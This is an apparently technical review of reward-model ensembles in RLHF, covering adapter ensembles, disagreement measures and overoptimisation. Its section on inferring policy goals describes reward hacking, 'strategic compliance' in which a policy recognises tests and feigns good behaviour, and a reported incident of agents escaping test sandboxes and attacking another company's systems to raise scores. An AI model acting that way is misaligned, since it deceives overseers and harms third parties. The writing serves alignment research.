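| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
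|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT-350M | Adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-350M | Diverse adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | Full fine-tuning | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 7B | Diverse adapter ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made no real difference on OPT-350M. On Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy by one point and lowered the calibration error by 0.011. This was a smaller improvement than the one from replacing full fine-tuning with an ordinary adapter ensemble.

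The calibration errors are so high that they are hard to interpret. By the usual definition, a model that is right 69% of the time has an error of 0.19 if it always reports 50% confidence, and 0.31 if it always reports 100%. The cause may be the printed formula, which groups comparisons by the winner's reward minus the loser's. The model is right whenever this difference is positive and wrong whenever it is negative, so nearly every group has an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The error then depends mostly on the size of the reward gaps, and small gaps give values just under 0.5, like five of the six in the table.

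The better evidence for the diversity term comes from training a policy against each ensemble. Zhai and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With the ordinary ensemble, the members' disagreement rose rapidly as KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good responses in that range from over-optimised ones at roughly 50 to 100. With the diverse ensemble, disagreement rose gradually throughout. This suggests that the ordinary members did differ, but that their disagreement was a poor indicator of when the policy had become over-optimised.

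### Policy results

UP-RLHF uses the ensemble's disagreement to lower the rewards given to a policy. For each response, it computes the standard deviation u of the five rewards and trains the policy on

r̄ − β (u − ū)

where ū is the average of u over all earlier responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. A separate term keeps the policy near its starting point. Some of u may only reflect the members' different zero points.

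For summaries, the policy was OPT-1.3B and the "gold" model, a stand-in for human judgement, was a fine-tuned GPT-J-6B. Zhai and colleagues relabelled the training comparisons with the gold model, so its scores matched the labels perfectly. For helpful replies, the policy and the reward model were both Llama 2 7B. The gold model was SteamSHP-XL, which has only 3 billion parameters but was trained on more preference data.

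Training a summarisation policy on the diverse ensemble's average reward still produced significant overoptimisation. Adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it in runs with four seeds. The gold score rose, while the reward model's score fell. On both tasks, the full method reached clearly higher gold scores than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and on summaries it also changed the starting policy less.

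These results support the uncertainty penalty more than the nuclear-norm term. The ordinary method used one fully fine-tuned reward model and no uncertainty penalty, so the comparison changed several things at once. The paper doesn't report a test of the same penalty on an ordinary adapter ensemble, which would have isolated the effect of the nuclear norm. Zhai and colleagues' method trained only 4.53% of the weights on OPT-350M and 1.25% on Llama 2 7B, but computing the nuclear norm took extra time. They warn that the uncertainty penalty may discourage good but unusual responses.

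### Linear heads compared with adapters

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of building a three-member reward ensemble from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The first used separate reward models. The second trained three linear heads together with the model they shared. The third gave each member its own adapter and head.

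Adapters alone did not perform well, because the starting model had never been trained to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore fully fine-tuned the shared model with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on another. The members shared this full fine-tuning as well as the pretraining, which probably made them more alike.

Each ensemble scored responses in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average reward. With n at 50, 100 and 200, the ensembles of separate reward models and of adapters did best on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare responses with a baseline. The adapter ensemble also did best in reinforcement learning, where memory limits ruled out testing separate reward models.

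The trained policies also answered questions from MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Reward ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, as labelled | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The label on the top row conflicts with the statement that separate models needed too much memory for reinforcement learning, so that row may describe a single reward model. Adapters beat linear heads by 0.15 points, which is small compared with the reported variation.

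Using the members' average reward worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from it. The gain over a single model may therefore have come mostly from averaging out errors, rather than from treating disagreement as a warning. As *RewardUQ* points out, the study measured only downstream performance, so it can't show whether the adapters had learned more varied rules than the heads.

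### Newer adapter ensembles

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured diversity more directly in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained pairs of adapters on small language models that had completed 62.5% of their training, then measured how much combining the two models' predictions reduced the average loss. This reduction is zero if the models always agree. The table gives each pair's reduction as a share of the reduction for two models trained separately from the start.

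| Model size | Adapters, rank 8 | Adapters, rank half the model's width | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 million parameters | 10.8% | 9.0% | 24.7% |
| 50 million | 10.0% | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| 170 million | 10.2% | 17.9% | 38.3% |

Pairs of adapters were less than half as diverse as pairs of models with all their weights trained from the same checkpoint. Their predictions were also worse, with even two adapters combined having a higher loss than one model with all its weights trained. Each condition had only one pair, and the optimiser settings also differed, so low rank may not explain the whole gap. This experiment continued ordinary language-model training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to reward models.

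*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) had more success with an ensemble of 16 policies. A policy trained to earn rewards while staying near a reference model implies a reward that is higher for responses the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. Each policy therefore counts as a hypothesis about the reward. The adapters modify only the final layer, which turns features into word probabilities, so they are closer to low-rank heads than to adapters that give each member its own features. The shared model is also trained, and it runs only once for all 16 members. The ensemble took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than a single policy.

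Random starting values alone did not make the ensemble members diverse enough. Menet and colleagues also gave each response a random weight that was drawn separately for each member. These weights averaged 1 and had a 37% chance of being 0. Removing them reduced diversity, and the adapters' learning rate also mattered. In the best runs, the policies' predictions diverged almost completely within the first 5% of training and then slowly converged. On three molecule-design tasks, the ensemble's variance had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50 with its squared error. Under their assumptions, a perfectly calibrated ensemble could reach at most 0.58. But these policies received new rewards for their own outputs throughout training. With a fixed dataset and a perfect proxy, reweighting would not help.

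The effect of rank on diversity is unclear. Menet and colleagues found that raising the rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased diversity, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that diversity rose with rank in their larger models and fell slightly in their smallest. A higher rank reduces the random variation in the first training step, but it gives members more freedom to diverge later, especially if they train on differently weighted data.

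Results from other fields are mixed as well. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes 261 adapted models for predicting brain activity. Changing the seed, adapter rank, choice of layers or subset of training data gave little diversity. Changing the pretrained model or the design of the output layers gave more, although the more diverse models tended to be weaker. If members have equal error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of an n-member average is

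σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

With ρ at 0.9, ten members reduce the variance by only 9%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 10%.

In image segmentation, *ST-LoRA* (2026) found less diversity among adapters than among fully fine-tuned models in one training setup, but nearly as much in another. *LoMETab* (2026), which trains models for tabular data from scratch, found that ensemble members of the form W + BA soon settled at a low level of diversity. With the same rank and number of members, their predictions stayed more diverse when the low-rank product multiplied the entries of W instead of being added to them.

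### Training adapters to make different predictions

No published adapter ensemble appears to have been trained with a DivDis, D-BAT or ACE loss. Daniels and colleagues used heads or separate models in their tests on text. The closest work is on images. Shamsi and colleagues use an ensemble of normalisation layers, while *DIVERSE* adds small modulation layers to a pretrained image classifier, then searches for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its predictions.

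Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a prediction-level diversity loss on language models, but they trained all the weights. They took a partly trained model, continued training one copy normally, and rewarded another for making different predictions. This increased their measure of diversity by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the models' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit of combining them.

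That experiment rewarded disagreement on the training text, where the next word was known. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use separate target data instead, so they may not face the same trade-off. A direct test could train two reward adapters on comparisons in which the better response is always longer, and apply ACE to unlabelled pairs in which length and quality sometimes conflict. Scoring each adapter on how often it prefers the better response, and how often it prefers the longer one, would show whether one had learned quality and the other length. Repeating the test with the nuclear-norm term, and again with no diversity term, would show whether ACE or the nuclear-norm term helped.

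## What disagreement between reward models shows

A reward model that has learned to reward quality and one that has learned to reward length will disagree about some answers, but two models that learned the same rule from noisy data may also disagree. To interpret a disagreement, a developer needs a measure that ignores meaningless differences between the models and a way to find out what caused the remaining differences.

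### Measuring disagreement

Suppose three reward models score two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.

| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Margin (A minus B) | P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

Models 1 and 2 score the same answer higher by the same margin, while model 3 scores the other answer higher. Yet the raw scores make model 1 look more similar to model 3 than to model 2. Models 1 and 3 differ by 3 points on A and 1 point on B, while models 1 and 2 differ by 4 points on each answer.

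The scores mislead because adding any constant C(x) to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt x leaves its preferences unchanged. In the table, model 2's scores are model 1's scores minus 4. The constant can differ for every prompt and every member. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its held-out comparisons, calibration and downstream behaviour, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

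The *standard deviation of scores* on a single response includes these constants. On answer A, it is 2.83 for models 1 and 2 and 2.12 for models 1 and 3. The *spread of margins*, the standard deviation of the members' margins on a pair, excludes them. It is 0 for models 1 and 2 and 2.83 for models 1 and 3.

The spread of margins can still exaggerate a disagreement. Margins of 8 and 12 are much further apart than margins of 0.5 and −0.5, but two members with margins of 8 and 12 both give A more than a 99.9% chance of winning, while two with margins of 0.5 and −0.5 prefer different answers. The *share of reversed preferences* avoids this problem by counting only the pairs on which two members pick different winners, but it treats margins of 0.01 and −0.01 the same as margins of 5 and −5. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) instead uses the variance of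 the members' preference probabilities, which is close to zero for margins of 8 and 12 and for margins of 0.01 and −0.01, and close to its maximum for margins of 5 and −5.

With more than two responses to a prompt, a developer can use *rank correlation*, which compares the order in which two members place them. Spearman's version, for n responses, is

1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Two members that rank five responses identically, except for swapping the top two, have a correlation of 0.9. Eisenstein and colleagues used this measure on five responses per prompt, which they sampled at intervals while a policy was training. The average correlation between their reward models fell during training, especially when the policy was free to move far from its starting point.

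A developer who needs to measure the spread of scores on single responses can centre the scores by subtracting each model's average over all the responses to the same prompt. In the table, this gives 1 and −1 for models 1 and 2, and −1 and 1 for model 3. Subtracting each model's average over the whole dataset is not enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that constants specific to a prompt still add to the measured disagreement after that correction.

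### Ten reward heads trained on the same data

The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* show how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers started with Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, and added one linear head. They trained both on about 50,000 preference pairs until the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine more heads, froze the shared model and trained only the heads for half a pass through the data. In the opening example, the ten heads gave very different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman.

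*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) tabulates the variance in scores across ten reward models on four parts of RewardBench. The score column is for the preferred response, and the last column is estimated from the other two. Scores run from 1 to 20, and a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of scores | Mean variance of margins | Variation common to both responses |
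|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

If a head's errors on the two responses were unrelated, the margins would have about twice the variance of the scores, or 8.4 for chat. The actual variance was 28% of that, so about 72% of the variance in chat scores came from both responses' scores rising or falling together. This estimate assumes that scores vary as much for the rejected responses as for the preferred ones.

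Constants therefore explain most, but not all, of the variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* treats the rest as real differences in preference between the heads. The data don't fully support this, because two heads with margins of 3 and 5 pick the same winner even though the variance of their margins is 2. The share of comparisons in which heads pick different winners would be more informative.

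The heads may also not have finished training. With enough training, linear heads on the same frozen features and data normally converge. These heads trained for 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and decayed. Their optimiser usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so most weights could move by at most about 0.01 in total. Common initialisation methods give a head this size random weights of roughly that magnitude. Much of the variation could therefore come from the starting weights.

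The tiny variance on reasoning doesn't mean that the heads scored the answers correctly, either. Two programs that differ by a single bug probably have nearly identical features, so every linear head would give them nearly identical scores.

### Four causes of disagreement

The disagreement that remains after removing the constants may come from too little data, noisy labels, people who want different things, or ensemble members that learned different rules. Each cause requires a different response from the developer.

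The simplest cause of disagreement is too little data. If the training set has only a handful of comparisons about tax law, for example, each member has to extrapolate from whatever else it has learned. To test for this, researchers can collect more comparisons of the same kind, retrain the members and measure the spread in their scores on the same disputed pairs. In simple statistical models, four times as much data halves the spread. Unfinished training can look similar, but in that case training longer on the existing data should also reduce the spread.

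Noisy labels come from tired annotators, mistaken clicks and near-ties. Noise on its own should make members unsure, not opposed. *RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard identity for the variance of a predicted label:

total variance = (variance of the members' probabilities) + (average of p(1 − p) across members)

Disagreement between the reward models reflects a lack of knowledge, and the uncertainty within each model's own prediction reflects noise. If two models both give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 is disagreement and 0.09 is noise. In practice, noise also increases disagreement, because models trained on small samples fit different mistakes. To test for noise, a developer can show people the same comparison twice and see how often they contradict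 themselves.

Some annotators consistently prefer short answers, while others consistently prefer detailed ones. An ordinary ensemble may not show this conflict. If every member trains on everyone's labels together, they may all learn that each kind of answer wins half the time, and so agree with each other. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits eight reward models, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so that the ensemble reproduces the split in people's votes. The ensemble matched those votes better than any single model that always picks the same winner could. Rank correlations over 100 responses to each of 50 prompts showed that the eight models also ranked responses differently. This disagreement reflects differences in what people want, so more labels should not remove it.

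Members can learn different rules because a preference label records which response won but not why. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the training objective doesn't capture which qualities decided a comparison or how much each mattered. To test for this cause, a developer can look for a feature that the disputed pairs share, then write new pairs that change only that feature. If padding an answer raises its score from one member and leaves its score from another unchanged, the two members treat length differently. The new pairs are essential because anyone who checks enough features on a fixed list of disputed pairs will find one that fits by chance.

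| Result on the disputed pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same person gives different answers when asked again | Noisy labels |
| Each person's answers are stable, but people differ | People want different things |
| People agree, and more training pairs of the same kind remove the split | Too little data |
| People agree, more pairs of the same kind don't help, and editing one feature changes the split | Different rules |

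The last two causes are not sharply distinct. If a proxy matches quality perfectly in the data, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. But length is an imperfect proxy in real preference data, so a large enough sample contains many cases where length and quality conflict, and more data might eventually distinguish them. A few labels on well-chosen conflicts would distinguish them much sooner.

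### Whether disagreement predicts error

A developer could use disagreement between reward models to decide when to distrust the reward if it were a good guide to error, but an early test was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of small language models on people's comparisons of summaries. Each member had its own randomly initialized final layer and its own random half of the data. They then used the ensemble to select further comparisons for training, picking from each set of 16 the one on which the members' probabilities varied most, until they had used 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

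This failure might have occurred because the disagreement was a poor guide to error, or because the comparisons were all about equally useful. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probabilities, which human labels don't provide. So they trained an "oracle" model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels sampled from it. They could then compare an ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error.

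The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members. By the usual calculation, a correlation of 0.36 means that disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' overall probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement between members predicted error poorly. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were too similar. The test also missed some errors, because it treated the oracle's judgments as correct even when they were wrong.

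Four years later, *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first two are ensembles, one of 20 small nonlinear heads and one of 8 low-rank adapters. The third uses dropout, which switches off random features before the last layer. Doing this 20 times gives 20 slightly different predictions from a single model. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which calculates its uncertainty from a formula.

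Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and these define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A comparison counts as confident if the intervals of its two responses don't overlap. The *confident-true rate* (CT) is the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and the *confident-false rate* (CF) is the share that are confident and wrong. If w is overall accuracy, the methods' ranking score is

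CT / ( w + 0.2(1 − w) ) − CF / ( (1 − w) + 0.2w )

For example, a model with 80% accuracy, a CT rate of 50% and a CF rate of 4% scores 0.48. A model with the same accuracy, a CT rate of 60% and a CF rate of 10% scores 0.44, because the additional confident mistakes lower the score more than the additional confident successes raise it.

The study trained these methods on three preference datasets, of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. The starting models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the study tried adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion. The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it after training on the smallest dataset. The starting model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Gains from size tapered off, which the researchers attribute to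 larger models being overconfident.

Calibration was fairly good. For the two models the study examines most closely, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was below 0.1, and the error in the confidence bounds was below 0.01. The second figure has to be read together with the confident-true rate, because bounds add to this error only when the truth falls outside them. A method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error.

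These results are more encouraging than the 2022 ones, but they don't test disagreement alone. A comparison can count as confident because its average margin is large, even if the members vary a good deal. Each interval also covers the score of a single response, so the constants matter again. Models 1 and 2 in the opening example have an average score of 3 for A and 1 for B, with a standard deviation of 2.83 for each. With β at 2, the setting for the 20 heads, the intervals overlap heavily and the comparison counts as unconfident, although the two models agree exactly on how much better A is than B. *RewardUQ* warns about this and includes a centring term in the training loss of its heads and adapters, but for some model sizes its search for the best settings set that term's weight to zero in the head ensemble.

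Formenti and colleagues tested the link between disagreement and error more directly, again with a synthetic oracle in place of people. In their small-scale experiments, the variance of the members' probabilities was informative about the ensemble's errors. They still call the link heuristic, because members can agree on the wrong answer, or disagree while their average picks the right one.

Part of the relationship between disagreement and error comes from how disagreement is measured. A given change in reward margin moves a probability about five times as far near 50% as near 95%. The models' probabilities therefore tend to vary more on close comparisons, which are also the ones any model is most likely to get wrong. A stricter test would check whether, among comparisons with the same average probability, those with more disagreement contain more errors.

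### Errors that leave no disagreement

However good the measure, it can't detect a mistake that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab make this precise with a simple model. Suppose that, after centring, the error of member j is c + u_j, where c is common to all J members and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

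The shared part c does not appear in the second formula. Take two ensembles of five members:

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Only separate errors | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The reward models in the second ensemble disagree eight times as much, but their average score is much more accurate. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the less accurate one.

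If every reward model in an ensemble scores padded answers 2 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if padding really were worth 2 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Telling them apart takes information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer.

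### From split rewards to split goals

A split between reward models might also say something about a policy. Suppose a developer trains a policy on one reward model and then examines an ensemble trained on the same preference data. A user has asked for a review of a weak business plan. Some members prefer a frank review, and others prefer a flattering one. It is tempting to infer that the policy may have learned either of two goals, to inform users or to please them. ("Goal" here means only what the policy's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations.)

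The inference assumes that the members split because they learned different rules, and not because of noise or a shortage of data. It also needs three further premises:

1. The policy's goal is among the members' hypotheses.
2. The policy generalises in the same way as the members.
3. The policy's behaviour on this input expresses its goal.

The policy's goal could easily be missing from the ensemble. Reward models learn to rate text, so their hypotheses are rules about text. A policy trains on the scores, and one rule that fits its training perfectly is to get a high score by any available means. Disagreement within the ensemble over frank and flattering reviews would not reveal a goal like that. Formenti and colleagues recount a case from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolated test environments and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging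 Face, to get a higher evaluation score.

Members of the ensemble can also disagree about behaviour for which the policy received a clear training signal. The preference data may be ambiguous, but the policy was trained with only one of the reward models, which gives each review a definite score. If many users asked for reviews during training and that model scored flattery higher, the policy was trained directly to flatter, however the other members score it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies do become closely tuned to the particular reward model that trains them. The disagreement is therefore most relevant to requests unlike any in the policy's training.

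Even on such requests, the policy may not generalise as the members do. A reward model learns from comparisons between finished texts, while a policy learns from scores on its own attempts, and a rule may be easier to apply when scoring than when writing. For example, recognising a correct proof is usually easier than producing one, so a policy might learn to sound confident where a reward model learned to check the steps. Starting both from the same pretrained model makes similar generalisation more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A developer could test whether the policy generalises similarly by training several policies on a small scale and checking whether they diverge more on inputs the reward models disagree on than on others.

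The last premise concerns how the policy acts on its goal. The simplest failure is a lack of skill, as when a policy that aims to inform still writes a poor review. A more serious problem is *strategic compliance*, in which a policy with an unintended goal behaves as its developers want because this serves that goal. A policy that aims to please might recognise the business plan as a test, expect the developers to approve of frankness, and write a frank review. It would then write the same review as a policy that aims to inform, so the input would still separate the two reward functions but not the two policies.

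To see how quickly the evidence weakens, suppose the two goals are equally likely at first. A policy that aims to inform writes a frank review 90% of the time, and a policy that aims to please does so 10% of the time unless it is complying.

| How often the pleasing policy complies | Chance that it writes a frank review | Probability of the informing goal after a frank review |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 90% |
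| In half of tests | 50% | 64% |
| Always | 90% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a frank review provides no evidence, and more tests of the same kind would not change that. A flattering review is still informative whenever compliance is incomplete. In the middle row, it raises to 83% the probability that the policy aims to please. Tests that look like ordinary use should make strategic compliance less likely, but a developer can't be sure that the policy didn't recognise them as tests.

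When any of these premises fails, we can still learn about the reward models from their disagreement. If they disagree because they learned different rules, the preference data didn't determine which response should score higher, and a person can decide that without knowing anything about the policy's goal.

### Sending disputed inputs to people

A labelling round could go as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and compute every member's margin on each pair.
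2. Rank the pairs by the variance of the members' probabilities, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Ask at least two people to label each of the most disputed pairs. Repeat some of the questions, and let people answer that neither response is better.
4. Mix in a random sample of pairs on which the members agree.
5. Use the answers to work out the likely cause of each split. Where people agree, add their labels to the training data. Where they consistently want different things, keep the labels separate by person or group.
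6. Retrain the members, or reweight them as HyRe does, and measure disagreement on new pairs.

Checking pairs on which the ensemble's members agree can catch errors they all share. If people reject the ensemble's choice on 20 out of 200 such pairs, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Some of those rejections will be the labellers' mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single outside judge can't be distinguished from an error shared by every member, and that comparing two judges with independent errors removes this effect. If two labellers are each wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of each other, both are wrong on only 0.25%. This protection is lost if both tend to make the same mistakes, so it helps to use different kinds of check, such as a person and a program that verifies the answer.

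Whether choosing disputed pairs works better than choosing random ones probably depends on why the ensemble members disagree. It helped DivDis, whose heads had learned separate rules, but it helped HyRe very little and Gleave and Irving's ensembles not at all. Gleave and Irving add that their experiment may understate the benefit, because the ensemble could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and a newly written pair might be more informative than any of them.

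Formenti and colleagues train language models to write such pairs. One model, the Leader, answers a prompt. A second model, the Follower, reads that answer and writes an alternative that makes the reward models disagree as much as possible. The Leader, meanwhile, learns to write answers for which this is difficult, so the Follower can't keep exploiting the same weakness. A penalty keeps both models close to ordinary reference models, which helps preserve the quality of the text. In an idealised version of the game with a finite set of responses, the Follower's best strategy is

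probability of an alternative ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × exp( variance / τ )

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.05, an alternative with a variance of 0.20 gets about 37 times as large a boost as one with a variance of 0.02.

The researchers want to find pairs on which the ensemble reverses a clear preference, so they exclude near-ties. On new prompts, the trained models produced more pairs on which the reward models disagreed strongly and the ensemble's ranking was wrong according to the synthetic oracle. The method might be less efficient with human labellers. The Follower's training rewards it only for disagreement, because the true preference is unknown at that stage, and some of the pairs it writes may have no clear winner.

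## Optimising a policy against an ensemble of reward models

Held-out comparisons measure how often reward models are wrong about typical responses. Optimisation selects the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because the models are wrong. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes every ensemble member score it too highly. A test on a few hundred responses would probably miss it. A search through ten responses has a 1% chance of finding such a response, but a search through a thousand has a 63% chance, and if the search finds one, it gets the top score. As the search gets stronger, true quality eventually stops rising or starts to fall, which is called *overoptimisation*.

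### Two ways to optimise

*Best-of-n selection*, which returns the highest-scoring of n sampled responses, leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

objective = (average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from the policy π, so it is zero if the policy hasn't changed from π₀. For best-of-n, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 8.4 for n = 12,500.

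The policy that maximises this objective makes each response exp(r/β) times as likely as before, up to a common factor. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, it becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others when β is 1, and 148 times when β is 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

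Best-of-n exploits errors more slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that if the error in the members' average score has a standard deviation of s, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winning response is overrated by at most s√(2 ln n) on average. (This ignores any constant added to every response's score.) For n = 12,500, the limit is 4.3s. In the earlier example of five members with mostly shared errors, the limit is 4.5 points, and adding similar members can't lower it below 4.3. With entirely separate errors, it is 2.7 points for five members and approaches zero as the ensemble grows.

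### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. Others take the median, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. (UP-RLHF subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead.) Suppose five members, whose scores share a zero point, rate four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
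|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 2.88 |
| D | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 2 | 3.28 |

A has the highest mean, B the highest median, C the highest minimum and D the highest score after the variance penalty. Using any of these rules amounts to guessing which members are wrong. Choosing A makes sense only if the score of 12 reflects something the other four members missed, and choosing B only if the two zeros are mistakes.

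If the members had different zero points, only the mean would be sure to make the same choice.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula for K members:

combined reward = −t ln[ (1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/t) ]

A large t gives the mean, and a t close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. Response A's scores are far from normal, so the two versions give different results. With t at 1, the full formula gives A a reward of 2.2, while the variance version gives −4, which is lower than any member's score. The variance penalty can therefore lower a response's reward because one member scored it too high. With five members, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend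 the variance version as a default for small ensembles.

If we add response E, a padded reply that deserves a score of 1 but gets 6 from every member, all four rules give it 6 and rank it first. Increasing λ doesn't help, because it lowers the rewards of A to D and leaves E's unchanged.

The choice of rule may matter less than having an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on school mathematics problems, with five judges choosing among 32 answers from a weak model. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of these differed reliably from the mean, but the five judges together beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most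 of those problems.

### Tests against a synthetic true reward

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of far more responses than people could judge. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They followed a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. The gold model also labelled about 46,000 training comparisons, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five ensemble members trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

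In best-of-n selection, ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation even at n = 12,500, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with β at 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, but three-member ensembles did noticeably worse.

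This result was encouraging, but the experiment's design favoured ensembles. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any feature, whereas annotators who like padding would bias every member towards it. The experiment also used the gold model to define quality, so it couldn't detect any bias that model shared with the ensemble. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but leave some errors that all members share.

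### Averaging the weights instead

An ensemble of five full reward models costs about five times as much to run as one. *WARM*, by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), avoids this cost by merging the members into a single model:

1. Start several reward models from the same pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune each on the same preference data, but with a different data order, learning rate and dropout rate. The starting points can also be different checkpoints from one earlier fine-tuning run.
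3. Average the models' weights, and use the result as the reward model.

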